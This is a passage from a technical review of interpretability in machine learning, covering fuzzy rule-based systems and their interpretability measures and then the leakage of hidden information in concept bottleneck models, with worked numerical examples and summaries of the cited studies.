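If the data come from a fan that slows as the room warms, so that f(x) = 80 − 1.5x, the curve for "high" becomes 1 − x/40, which was the original curve for "low". The wording of the rules hasn't changed, but the fan now does the opposite of what they seem to mean. An unlimited hidden term g could produce the same reversal, but here the speed must stay between 20 and 80 because it is still an average of the two conclusions.

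Few algorithms have this much freedom, because designers restrict the shapes of the curves. Riid and Rüstern (2000), in *Interpretability Versus Adaptability in Fuzzy Systems*, use a scheme by Jager in which every curve is a triangle that ends where its neighbours peak. Neighbouring triangles always cross at a height of 0.5, so the fuzzy sets stay distinct. But the algorithm can still move the peaks. It could move the peak of "high" from 40 degrees to 10, a temperature few people would call high, and the sets would still be distinct. The fan would then run at 80 in a room at 10 degrees, where the original curves gave 35.

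### A second model for the gaps

Separating the rules prevents the overlap problem, but between the two regions a first-order system averages formulas that don't hold there. *A Saturation Based Interpolation Method for Fuzzy Systems* (Navarro, Ario and colleagues, 2005) illustrates this with the curve 1/(0.1x + 0.01), which is positive from 0 to 1. One rule gives the tangent to the curve at 0, 100 − 1000x, and the other gives the tangent at 1, roughly 17.4 − 8.3x. The first rule applies alone up to 0.04 and the second from 0.5.

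Suppose the two rules have equal shares at 0.27, halfway across the gap. The first gives −170 and the second gives 15, so the system outputs about −77. The true value is 27, so the output has the wrong sign even though each rule correctly describes the curve near its own point. An algorithm that fits the rules to the whole curve can reduce this error by changing the two formulas, but they are then no longer tangents, so a reader can't trust them even near 0 and 1.

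Riid and Rüstern added their black-box model in 2005 to deal with this interpolation problem. The title of a 2004 forerunner, *Takagi-Sugeno systems with improved interpretability and interpolation using a complementary interpolation model*, names both aims. Improving interpolation can help interpretability because the black-box model corrects the average, so the rules can describe local behaviour without having to make up for errors in the gaps. In the example, the correction would be zero at 0 and at 1, where the tangents touch the curve, and about 104 at 0.27.

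This helps someone who wants to know how the system behaves near 0, but it is little help in predicting the output at 0.27, where the correction is almost four times as large as the correct output. If the design keeps the second model's output small inside each rule's own region, the rules constrain the system's output there but not in the gaps between regions. Without such a limit, the second model could override the rules anywhere, like the fan's term g.

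The average can also be fixed without a black box. Navarro and colleagues hold each formula constant once x leaves the region where it is valid. The first rule then stays at 60, its value at 0.04, and the second at about 13, its value at 0.5. Halfway between them the system outputs about 37. That is still 10 too high but far better than −77, and a reader can work it out from the rules. The method is harder to apply with several inputs and irregularly shaped regions, because the system then has to find the nearest point of each region.

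### Whether accuracy costs readability

The results of an experiment by Riid and Rüstern (2000) are more encouraging than the common assumption that a more accurate fuzzy model must be harder to read would suggest. Riid and Rüstern still spoke of a trade-off, and Bhatia's *Explainability and Efficiency in Fuzzy Logic Systems* (2026) also starts from a "persistent trade-off" between interpretability and performance.

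The test system had one input and six rules, chosen so that its output curve included a steep rise that is difficult to approximate. New systems were fitted to 201 evenly spaced samples from it using several methods. One method, ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system), adjusts the membership functions by gradient descent and the rules' conclusions by least squares. Others began by clustering similar data points and making a rule for each group. The results below are for Takagi-Sugeno systems, and the error is the root mean square error, a measure of the typical gap between output and target.

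| Fitting method | Error | Could the rules be read as local descriptions? |
|---|---|---|
| ANFIS, evenly spaced start | 0.0180 | Fairly well |
| ANFIS, with strongly overlapping curves | 0.0128 | No |
| Gustafson–Kessel clustering, 6 clusters, then least squares | 0.0121 | Yes |
| Subtractive clustering, 8 clusters, then least squares | 0.0161 | Generally not |
| Gustafson–Kessel clustering, then ANFIS | 0.0039 | Yes |

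Starting ANFIS from the clusters separated the curves and produced the most accurate system, with readable rules. Its error was less than a third of that of the more accurate ANFIS fit in the first two rows, which had unreadable rules. The fits in those two rows suggest a trade-off between accuracy and readability only when compared with each other. Subtractive clustering produced generally unreadable rules without being especially accurate.

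Restricting the rules can never lower the smallest possible error, but a training algorithm may stop well above that minimum. When Riid and Rüstern trained a simpler kind of fuzzy system by gradient descent, the error got stuck at 0.0779. Training the conclusions first and the curves afterwards reduced it to 0.0232. Starting with a system that already reflects the structure of the data can therefore help with both accuracy and readability. Where several rule sets fit equally well, as in the y = x example, choosing the readable one does not increase the error.

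The experiment is small, and its design favours finding a system that is both accurate and readable. The data came from a fuzzy system with readable rules, so Riid and Rüstern knew that a good readable description existed, which isn't guaranteed for data from a factory or a hospital. They also judged by eye whether the rules were valid descriptions, since there was no accepted measure, and they note that this is hardly possible beyond three dimensions. Still, one accurate and readable system is enough to show that the two goals don't always conflict, and the two ANFIS fits show that a low error is no evidence that the rules mean what they appear to mean.

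### Hüllermeier's objection and the replies

Hüllermeier criticises "the myth of interpretability" and thinks that fuzzy models built from data are often less interpretable than other kinds. An accurate model usually needs many rules, which interact in ways that are hard to follow even if each rule is clear. Weights and elaborate methods of combining the rules make this worse. The curves that define the fuzzy terms depend on a random sample of data and perhaps on a few outliers, so there may be no everyday word that fits them, let alone one that different users would understand in the same way. Showing users the curves may overload them with technical detail, while showing only words assumes that someone has found the right ones.

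Hüllermeier also points out that people used to produce the model and now consume it. Someone who receives a model from an algorithm has to learn what it means from the model alone.

Limiting the overlap between curves answers part of this objection. Riid and Rüstern found that such limits protect the link between the rules and the output. In a standard system with triangular curves, neighbouring curves only need to cross at a height of 0.5 or less. Smooth curves never quite reach zero, so Takagi-Sugeno systems that use them need a different condition. The best safeguard is to give every rule a region where no other rule has much effect. Zhou and Gan (2009), in *Extracting Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Rules with Interpretable Submodels via Regularization of Linguistic Modifiers*, build this safeguard into the fitting. They give each curve an adjustable exponent that widens the part near 1 and narrows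 the overlap with its neighbours. As the exponent grows, the fuzzy sets approach ordinary sets, with each rule either fully on or off.

Another remedy is to change what the algorithm minimises. Yen and Gillespie (1999), in *Fuzzy Modeling with Local and Global Objectives*, warn that fitting only the overall output may leave individual rules misleading. The usual global error compares the target with the average of all the rules. A local error compares it with each rule separately:

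global error = Σ (target − Σ wᵢyᵢ)²

local error = Σ Σ wᵢ(target − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is what rule i gives, wᵢ is its share, and the outer sum runs over the data. In the y = x example, the global error is zero for every version of the rules. The local error for a single data point is about 25 with the misleading rules and never more than 0.25 with the sensible ones, so it picks out the version that a reader would want.

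But local fitting works badly if the overlap remains. With the shares fixed at 0.55 − 0.1x and 0.45 + 0.1x, and x spread evenly from 0 to 1, minimising the local error gives conclusions of about 0.48 and 0.52. These are no longer absurd, but the system now outputs roughly 0.5 for every input. Here local fitting does reduce accuracy, because the curves are wrong. In the car model, by contrast, Johansen and colleagues found that local fitting brought the local models close to the true linearisations with no significant loss in overall prediction. Zhou and Gan report that even a combination of local and global fitting left some local models behaving oddly when nothing kept the fuzzy sets distinct, so they adjust the curves as well.

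These repairs make a rule describe the system's behaviour in its region more accurately. They don't make "high" match anyone's idea of a high temperature, and they don't by themselves reduce the number of rules. A full grid of rules grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Riid and Rüstern mention five inputs and seven fuzzy sets per input as the usual upper limits in fuzzy applications. A system with a rule for every combination at those limits would have 16,807 rules, and nobody would read them all, even if each were accurate in its own region.

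## What the interpretability indices for fuzzy systems measure

People most often start judging how interpretable a fuzzy system is by counting its rules. A rule count doesn't measure whether the label "high" still refers to high values, and researchers have proposed many other measures. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, classified the measures by whether they concern complexity or semantics, and by whether they apply to the rule base or the fuzzy partition. Semantic measures assess whether the labels and rules keep their meaning. A fuzzy partition is the set of membership functions that divides up a variable's range.

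| | Rule base | Fuzzy partition |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules, number of conditions | Number of membership functions, number of features |
| Semantics | Consistency, number of rules that fire at once, transparency of rule structure, cointension | Coverage, normalisation, distinguishability, complementarity, relative measures |

Gacto and colleagues classified the papers in the field and found that most used complexity measures, and that no semantic measure had gained wide acceptance. Alonso and colleagues say that complexity affects readability, which is the effort it takes to read the rules and keep them in mind, while semantics affects comprehensibility, which is whether someone who has read the rules understands how the system behaves.

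### Counting rules and conditions

The fan controller has two rules, two conditions, two membership functions and one feature (an input variable). A system with n features, m labels for each, and a rule for every combination of labels has mⁿ rules and n × mⁿ conditions. With five features and three labels for each, it has 243 rules and 1,215 conditions. Gacto and colleagues consider the number of conditions the more complete measure because it reflects both the number of rules and their length.

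Designers often base limits on these counts on human memory. Alonso and colleagues report that psychological studies suggest at most nine fuzzy sets per variable, and that three to five are usually convenient. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) cites one recommendation of seven plus or minus two features and another of at most three conditions per rule.

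One way to reduce the counts is to split a large system into a hierarchy of small ones. *An Exploratory Study of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems Approach in A Recommendation System* (Razak, Abd Halim and colleagues, 2019) does this with a system that uses five skill ratings to advise students on whether to become web programmers. The "flat" version needs 243 rules. The hierarchical version has four small systems with nine rules each, 36 in total. Two of them each combine a pair of skills into an intermediate variable, the third combines those two variables into another, and the fourth combines that variable with the fifth skill to produce the advice.

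To compare the versions, Razak and colleagues used an index that runs from 0 to 1:

HFSi = Σ lᵢ × (average score of the small systems in layer i)

Here lᵢ is the weight of layer i, and the score of each small system comes from an older index for flat systems. The hierarchical version scored 0.4932 and the flat version 0.0642.

The score is higher because the parts are small. Each of the four systems has two inputs, three labels per input and nine rules, and scores 0.4932, so their weighted average is also 0.4932. If the layer weights still added up to 1, a chain of forty such systems would score the same, although a reader would have to follow 360 rules and 39 intermediate variables.

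The intermediate variables are hard to interpret even in the small version. One of them, "Comb_skill 2", combines knowledge of programming languages with a rating for problem solving, communication and organisation. It is unclear what it means for a student's "Comb_skill 2" to be "Medium", and the index doesn't measure this difficulty. Razak and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover the meaning of the fuzzy sets or of the intermediate variables.

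### Measuring the membership functions

Gacto and colleagues list four properties a fuzzy partition should have. Coverage requires every value of the variable to belong to at least one fuzzy set. Normalisation requires every curve to reach 1 somewhere. Complementarity requires the membership degrees at each value to add up to about 1. Distinguishability requires the curves for different labels to differ clearly. The fan's curves for "low" and "high" satisfy all four.

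Khaled and colleagues describe three ways to measure distinguishability. The Jaccard index divides the area that two curves share by the area that they cover together. For the fan, these areas are 10 and 30, so the index is 1/3. The possibility measure is the greatest degree to which any one value belongs to both sets:

P(A, B) = max over x of min(A(x), B(x))

For the fan this is 0.5, at 20 degrees. The third measure is for bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and widths σ₁ and σ₂:

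S = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²), d = 1/(1 + S)

Lower values mean more distinct curves on all three measures. The third also depends on the units. Two equally wide curves centred on 0 and 40 degrees give d = 1/41, or about 0.02, but if an engineer rescales the temperature to run from 0 to 1, the same curves give 0.5.

No single property is enough to rule out misleading rules. The system that computes y = x from the conclusions −4.5 and 5.5 can use its shares, 0.55 − 0.1x and 0.45 + 0.1x, as membership functions. At every x they add up to 1 and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The possibility measure is 0.5, the same as for the fan. But neither curve rises above 0.55, so the partition fails normalisation. The Jaccard index of 0.90 also indicates the overlap. Dividing both curves by 0.55 would fix the normalisation without changing the output, because the weighted average divides by the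 total. The possibility measure would then rise to 0.91, and the degrees would add up to 1.82 instead of 1.

Moving curves apart improves distinguishability but reduces coverage, because it leaves values in between that no label describes well. For this reason Alonso and colleagues define coverage with a minimum degree, usually 0.5. *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares* (2008) applies the same idea to rules, measuring the share of data points that activate at least one rule. In one example, requiring activation to reach a threshold lowered the share from 99% to 66%. The third of the data that no longer counted lay at the edges of the rules, where none of them applied strongly.

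Khaled and colleagues use coverage, normality and distinguishability as design constraints in a system that predicts how much water passes through a desalination membrane. They give each of three inputs the labels "low", "medium" and "high", with evenly spaced Gaussian curves that training cannot move. They also use membrane physics to replace several raw measurements with one quantity that engineers understand, the difference in osmotic pressure. The system starts with a grid of 27 rules, and an algorithm deletes those that rarely apply. It predicts about as well as systems built by clustering.

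Its curves are very distinct. Each curve's width is a quarter of the distance between neighbouring peaks, so neighbours cross at a height of e⁻², or about 0.14. Under the stricter definition of coverage, which requires a membership of at least 0.5, the three labels cover about 59% of an input's range. A pressure halfway between "low" and "medium" fits neither label well. The constraints also apply only to the rules' conditions. Least squares fits the conclusions to the system's overall output, so a rule's conclusion can still mislead where rules overlap.

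Instead of fixing the curves, designers can let training move them and penalise violations of the semantic constraints, as *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) describes. The penalty makes violations less likely, but they can still occur if the gain in accuracy outweighs it.

A partition can satisfy all four properties even if an algorithm has swapped the curves for "low" and "high". Alonso and colleagues list a further constraint that rules out this swap by requiring the curves to keep the natural order of their labels. But an algorithm could move the peak of "high" from 40 degrees to 10 without changing the order. To detect that change, a measure has to compare the curve with what "high" is supposed to mean.

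Relative measures do this by comparing each curve with a reference curve, which may come from an expert. The best known is GM3M, the geometric mean of three metrics:

GM3M = ∛(δ × γ × ρ)

The metrics compare a curve before and after tuning by the position of its peak (δ), the ratio of its left side to its right side (γ), and its area (ρ). Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014) work through an example with a triangle that starts at 2.6, peaks at 3.5 and ends at 6.7. After tuning, it starts at 2.4, peaks at 2.8 and ends at 7.1. The peak has moved by 0.7 out of an allowed 1.6, so δ = 1 − 0.7/1.6 = 0.56. The ratio of the sides has changed from 0.9/3.2 to 0.4/4.3, so γ = 0.33. The areas are 2.05 and 2.35, so ρ = 0.87. The geometric mean of the three metrics, GM3M, is about 0.55. For a whole partition, each metric takes its value from the worst curve.

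If the peak of the fan's "high" may move by at most 20 degrees, moving it by 30 makes both δ and the index zero. The index's usefulness depends on its reference, though. Galende and colleagues used evenly spaced curves as the reference in their experiments, so a score of 1 there means that the curves are still evenly spaced, whether or not anyone would use the labels that way.

Galende and colleagues also extended GM3M to systems whose curves have no names, by pairing each curve with the nearest reference curve. In a system with named curves, this version would miss a swap of "low" and "high", because it would pair the new "high" with the old "low" and measure no movement.

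### Checking each rule against the output

Rules can interact in confusing ways even if every label has a sensible curve. A rule base is consistent if rules with similar conditions have similar conclusions. Another common measure is the average number of rules that fire for an input, where a rule fires if its conditions hold to a degree above zero. The fewer rules fire, the easier it is for a user to work out what each one contributed. In the fan controller, both rules fire at every temperature between 0 and 40 degrees, so the average is 2. *Fingrams* (2013) presents the same information in a diagram of which rules fire together, so that an expert can look for redundant or inconsistent ones.

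Galende and colleagues object that the number of rules firing is not the real problem. If ten rules fire together and all lead to the same conclusion, the system is longer than it needs to be, but any one of the ten describes the output correctly. A rule misleads people only when the system's output contradicts it. They therefore propose a Rule Meaning Index, which tests each rule in three steps:

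1. Set every input to the value that best fits the rule's conditions.
2. Run the whole system, with all its rules, and record the output O.
3. Find the degree to which O belongs to the fuzzy set in the rule's own conclusion.

The index for the whole system is the lowest degree for any rule. Suppose "about 5.5" in the rule "if x is large, y is about 5.5" is a triangular fuzzy set from 4.5 to 6.5. In the misleading version of the y = x system, x = 1 fits "large" best, and the output there is 1. That is outside the triangle, so the rule's degree is 0, and so is the index. With the sensible rule "if x is large, y is about 1", the output fits the conclusion perfectly, so the rule's degree is 1.

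Galende and colleagues used several algorithms to build systems for nine datasets. The table gives average results before further tuning for two of the algorithms on five of the datasets. L-IRL (linguistic iterative rule learning) keeps the evenly spaced curves unchanged, while NEFPROX, a neuro-fuzzy method, adjusts them.

| Dataset | L-IRL: rules | L-IRL: GM3M | L-IRL: Rule Meaning Index | NEFPROX: rules | NEFPROX: GM3M | NEFPROX: Rule Meaning Index |
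|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic strength | 75.4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 14.8 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Quake | 227.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 53.6 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Abalone | 50.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 72.0 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Treasury | 33.0 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Mortgage | 31.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 78.2 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The L-IRL systems have perfect scores for their curves, but on two datasets they contain at least one rule that the system's output flatly contradicts. Fewer rules do not reliably mean a higher Rule Meaning Index either. On four of the nine datasets, including abalone and treasury, NEFPROX produced more rules than L-IRL but had a higher index.

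The zeros may look worse than they are, because a single bad rule among 228 is enough to produce one. Some of the difference between the systems probably comes from how they calculate their output. L-IRL averages the conclusions of the rules that fire, which pulls the output away from each of them, whereas NEFPROX takes its output from the peak of the most strongly supported conclusion. The index also tests each rule only at its best-fitting input, so it reveals little about the system's behaviour between rules.

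### Testing whether the rules obey logic

The Rule Meaning Index compares a rule with the output but doesn't consider what readers infer from several rules together. For that, Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, distinguish between a model's explicit and implicit semantics. The explicit semantics is what the rules mean according to the model's formal settings, such as its curves and its formula for "and". The implicit semantics is what the words convey to a reader. A model is cointensive to the extent that the two agree. (Gacto and colleagues define cointension differently, as closeness between the model's inputs and outputs and those of the thing it models, which is more like accuracy.)

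Implicit semantics is hard to measure because it is in people's heads, so Mencar and colleagues instead test an assumption they expect any reader to make. This assumption, which they call the "logical view", is that the rules obey the ordinary laws of logic. An earlier paper, *A Logic-Based Approach for Evaluating Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers* (2009), sets out the procedure. It treats the rules as rows of a truth table, simplifies the table with a variant of the Quine–McCluskey algorithm (a standard method for shortening logical formulas), turns the result back into fuzzy rules, and compares the accuracy of the old and new rules. If the laws of logic hold in the model, the simplification should change the accuracy very little.

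Take a controller that only switches a fan on or off. The temperature has the same two curves as before. Humidity has two curves of the same shape, so that 50% humidity is low to degree 0.5 and high to degree 0.5. There are three rules:

- If the temperature is high and the humidity is high, the fan is on.
- If the temperature is high and the humidity is low, the fan is on.
- If the temperature is low, the fan is off.

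The controller uses whichever rule applies to the highest degree. In the truth table, humidity makes no difference to the fan, so the rules reduce to two: if the temperature is high, the fan is on, and if the temperature is low, the fan is off.

Whether the controller matches this simplification depends on its formula for "and". Suppose first that it takes the smaller of the two membership degrees. At 24 degrees and 50% humidity, the temperature is high to degree 0.6 and low to degree 0.4. The first two rules apply to degree 0.5 and the third to degree 0.4, so the fan is on. The simplified rules also turn it on, by 0.6 to 0.4. The two versions give the same result at every temperature and humidity, so this controller passes the test.

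Suppose instead that the controller multiplies the degrees, which is just as common. The first two rules then apply to degree 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the third still applies to degree 0.4, so the fan is off, whereas the simplified rules turn it on. At 50% humidity, the two versions disagree at all temperatures between 20 and about 26.7 degrees. If all temperatures and humidities are equally likely, they disagree in about 7.5% of cases, so if the original rules are always right, the simplified ones are right about 92.5% of the time. Humidity therefore affects this controller's output, although anyone reading the rules would conclude that it doesn't.

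The two controllers have the same rules and curves, so they get identical scores on every complexity and partition measure. Only a test that runs the system can distinguish them.

Mencar and colleagues (2011) applied the test to classifiers that various learning algorithms had built from one well-known dataset. Some classifiers that were interpretable by structural measures failed, and Mencar and colleagues concluded that the wording of those classifiers' rules was not appropriate. A good structural score therefore doesn't guarantee that the rules mean what they seem to, though results from a single dataset don't show how common the problem is. Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar (2011), in *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*, also applied the test to structurally simple classifiers that predict the course of a kidney disease.

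Designers can aim for cointension from the start. *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2011) describes classifiers that were accurate, highly cointensive and still simple enough to read.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the rules can't be simplified, they stay the same and the classifier passes automatically. Two sets of rules can also be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Most importantly, the laws of logic hold whatever the labels are, so replacing "high" with "G2", or swapping "high" and "low" throughout the rules, would not change the result. The test therefore checks only whether people can reason with the rules, even if they don't understand the words in them.

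*An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2011) reports two sets of experiments to find classifiers with a low error and either few rules firing or a low "logical view index", which measures how well the rules satisfy the laws of logic. Reducing the number of rules firing also reduced the logical view index, but the reverse did not hold.

The on-off controller suggests why. When only one rule fires, the system follows that rule, so the rules can't combine in an illogical way. The version that multiplies departs from logic at inputs where all three rules fire. But all three also fire at those inputs in the version that takes the smaller degree, and that version follows logic perfectly.

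### Reading effort and understanding

Alonso and colleagues justify the complexity measures by the limits of short-term memory, since a person can hold only so many rules and labels in mind. On this view, a rule count is meant to measure reading effort. That is a more modest aim than explaining how a system behaves, and the count seems a sensible measure of it. They also regard the count as objective, because it only involves counting the parts of a model.

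However, there is little evidence from actual readers. *Interpretability and complexity of design in the creation of fuzzy logic systems* notes that many studies had claimed that fewer rules make a system more interpretable, but none had considered the question from a human perspective. *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (2009) reports a poll on interpretability whose answers varied so widely that the paper recommends adapting the index to each problem and user instead of relying on a single number.

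In *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025) presented FuzzIC, a tool that calculates several interpretability criteria from the literature, and tested the criteria in a user study. Some criteria captured features that significantly improved interpretability in practice, while others mattered less than expected. A designer who picks a criterion because it is popular may therefore be optimising something that makes little difference to users.

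The defence also implies that a good score, such as a low rule count, is not evidence of how a model works. Complexity measures depend only on the text of the rules and the number of curves. Exchanging the fan controller's curves for "low" and "high" changes neither, so every complexity measure gives both versions the same score, even though one speeds the fan up as the room warms and the other slows it down.

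This mistake is easy to build into a design process. Ishibuchi, Kaisho and Nojima (2009), in *Complexity, interpretability and explanation capability of fuzzy rule-based classifiers*, observe that researchers often try to maximise interpretability by minimising complexity. An algorithm that searches only for few rules and low error does nothing to keep the labels meaningful. Pota, Esposito and De Pietro, in *Interpretability Indexes for Fuzzy Classification in Cognitive Systems*, avoid the confusion by reporting separate indices for readability and semantic interpretability.

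A short rule base makes it easier to find out how a model works. Computing the Rule Meaning Index takes one run of the system per rule, so a system with nine rules needs only nine runs, and an engineer can investigate every failure by hand.

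## Concept labels that carry hidden information

An engineer can look up the curve that defines "high" in a fuzzy system, but a concept in a concept bottleneck model has no such curve. A neural network gives the concept a score, usually between 0 and 1, and people read any score near 1 as "yes". The label predictor, which predicts the label from the concepts, receives the exact score and can use small differences that people ignore.

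Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the concept doesn't help. During training, however, the network has come to give crows a score of 0.91 and ravens a score of 0.93. The label predictor calculates

100 × (score − 0.92)

and answers "raven" if the result is positive. The result is −1 for every crow and +1 for every raven, so the model labels every bird correctly. Anyone who checks the concept will find that it is correct for every bird too.

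The gap between 0.91 and 0.93 is leakage, because it carries information that the name "black wings" doesn't. Because of this leakage, a user can cause an error by confirming something true that the model had already predicted. If the user confirms that a crow has black wings by setting the score to 1, the formula gives 8 and the model's answer changes from "crow" to "raven".

### Why training produces leakage

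Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute leakage to the training objective in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The network represents each concept with a component made up of one or more numbers. Training rewards the model when the components together predict the label and each component predicts its own concept. Each component therefore has to contain information about its concept, but it can also contain other information. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire image and still meet both goals.

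The crow model shows how strong the incentive can be. With the usual training loss, scoring a crow 0.91 instead of 0.93 raises the concept loss for that crow by about 0.02, but telling the birds apart lowers the model's label loss from 0.69 to 0.31.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) identify several conditions that make leakage worse. Training may put too little weight on the concepts, the components may have room for much more than a yes or no, or the label predictor may be too simple for the true relationship between concepts and label. Most importantly, the list of concepts may leave out something that the label depends on. The paper gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread,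 and no concept records this, the model may store information about the spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes that information.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the label from leakage between concepts. Their concept-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much a predicted concept ĉ and the true concept c reveal about the label y:

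CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

If there are as many crows as ravens, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept gives no information about y, but the score determines y completely, so the CTL is 1, the maximum. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other beyond what the true concepts do:

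ICL = max(0, I(ĉ₁, ĉ₂)/√(H(ĉ₁)H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁, c₂)/√(H(c₁)H(c₂)))

Suppose "black wings" and "long beak" are unrelated and each is true of half the birds. If the wing score takes four equally common values, one for each combination of wings and beak, and the beak score takes only two, the scores share 1 bit. Their entropies are 2 bits and 1 bit, so the ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Parisini and colleagues suggest that this kind of leakage can help a model correct its own errors, since the label predictor can get information about the beak from the wing score if the beak score is poor.

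Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure what all the predicted concepts together reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true ones:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets. With little data, the estimate was sometimes negative, although the quantity itself cannot be.

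A simpler measure needs only accuracy. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the amount by which a model beats the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

One of their tests has ten kinds of clothing, but the concepts sort them into only six groups. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, for example, are all "tops". A predictor that knows only the true concepts can get at most one kind per group right, which gives 60% accuracy. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 91%, so Λ, the difference between the two, is 31 percentage points. Λ is easy to understand, but it can't detect leakage when the true concepts already allow 100% accuracy, because no model can exceed that.

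*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) looks for label information in concepts that should have little of it. The researchers rank the concepts from least to most relevant to the label, then train pairs of simple classifiers to predict the label from the first concept, the first two, and so on. One classifier in each pair uses the true concepts and the other uses the predicted ones. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average advantage of using the predicted concepts. On images of simple 3D shapes, a standard model scored 0.18 even though its concept predictions were almost perfect.

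### Side channels

Some designers deliberately add a side channel, a direct route from the image to the label predictor that bypasses the concepts, to make up for missing concepts. This channel plays the same role as the unreadable term g in the fan controller. In the clothing test, Kalampalikis and colleagues' own design got 57% right without a side channel and 92% with one.

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure how much a model with a side channel relies on its concepts by calculating "concept channel importance", the concepts' share of the model's total predictive power. Each channel's contribution is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to the other channel. If the concepts' share is close to 0, correcting them does nothing. The researchers aim for a share above 0.5 and encourage it by randomly switching off the side channel during training.

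With two channels, a share above 0.5 means that the concepts alone predict the label better than the side channel alone. It doesn't limit how often the side channel overrides the concepts. The clothing test is somewhat reassuring, though, because the side channel's output varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts can't tell apart, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can.

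### Hard concepts and minimal concepts

The simplest way to stop leakage is to use hard concepts, rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. Crows and ravens then both score 1, so the score no longer distinguishes them. Parisini and colleagues found that the CTL and ICL of hard models were close to zero on every dataset they tried.

Makonnen and colleagues point out that hard concepts can still leak information, though less than soft ones. If a network wrongly predicts "no" for "black wings" on many crows but few ravens, its mistakes are a clue to the species. A label predictor can learn to use this clue only if it trains on predicted concepts, so the one in Parisini and colleagues' hard models cannot, because it trains on the true concepts.

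Hard concepts can reduce accuracy. In the clothing test, two kinds of model with hard concepts got 52% and 58% right, compared with 91% for the standard model.

Almudévar and colleagues propose a "minimal" concept bottleneck model that keeps the scores but tries to remove everything else from them. Their condition is

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

where X is the image, Cⱼ is a concept and Zⱼ is its component. Once someone knows whether the concept is present, the component should reveal nothing more about the image. The formula resembles the one for completeness in reasoning text, but here it applies to each concept separately.

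The condition is very strict. Scores of 0.99 for clear photographs of black wings and 0.7 for blurred ones may be good probabilities, but they violate the condition because they reveal how clear the photograph is.

To approach the condition, Almudévar and colleagues add a training penalty that grows with the squared distance between a component and its target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A model that puts crows at 2.8 and ravens at 3.2 is penalized for both deviations from 3. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each component, so a gap of 0.4 between the species is hard to detect. Standard models add no noise, so their label predictors can use a gap of any size.

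The method worked very well on one set of artificial images, in which the label was an object's shape. Almudévar and colleagues left the object's horizontal position out of the concepts, although it helps to predict the label. In a standard model, the components removed 28% of the uncertainty about this position that remained once the concepts were known. With the strongest penalty they removed none of it, but accuracy on the label fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. A hard model got 24.2%, so the concepts alone seem to support an accuracy of only about 25%, and the rest of the standard model's accuracy probably came from leakage.

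On ordinary photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the same penalty reduced the corresponding figure only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is still difficult when images vary a lot. A minimal model's concepts may therefore still contain hidden information, so someone still has to measure it.

### A near-zero score with no constraint

*Measuring What Matters* reports the CTL and ICL of four kinds of model that sort cartoon robots into two types by physical features such as foot shape. The standard model gives each concept a score. The embedding model gives each concept a vector, and the probabilistic model gives it a probability distribution over vectors. The energy-based model trains one network to detect the concepts and predict the label together.

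The table also shows how accuracy changed when the researchers replaced some of a model's concepts with either the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no, or the true values. These changes are in percentage points and cover only the robots whose concepts they replaced. The leakage scores come from a single training run.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change with the model's own answers | Change with true values |
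|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The energy-based model has by far the best leakage scores. Until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from the image and not from the concepts, so its concept scores don't constrain the label and don't need to carry hidden information about it.

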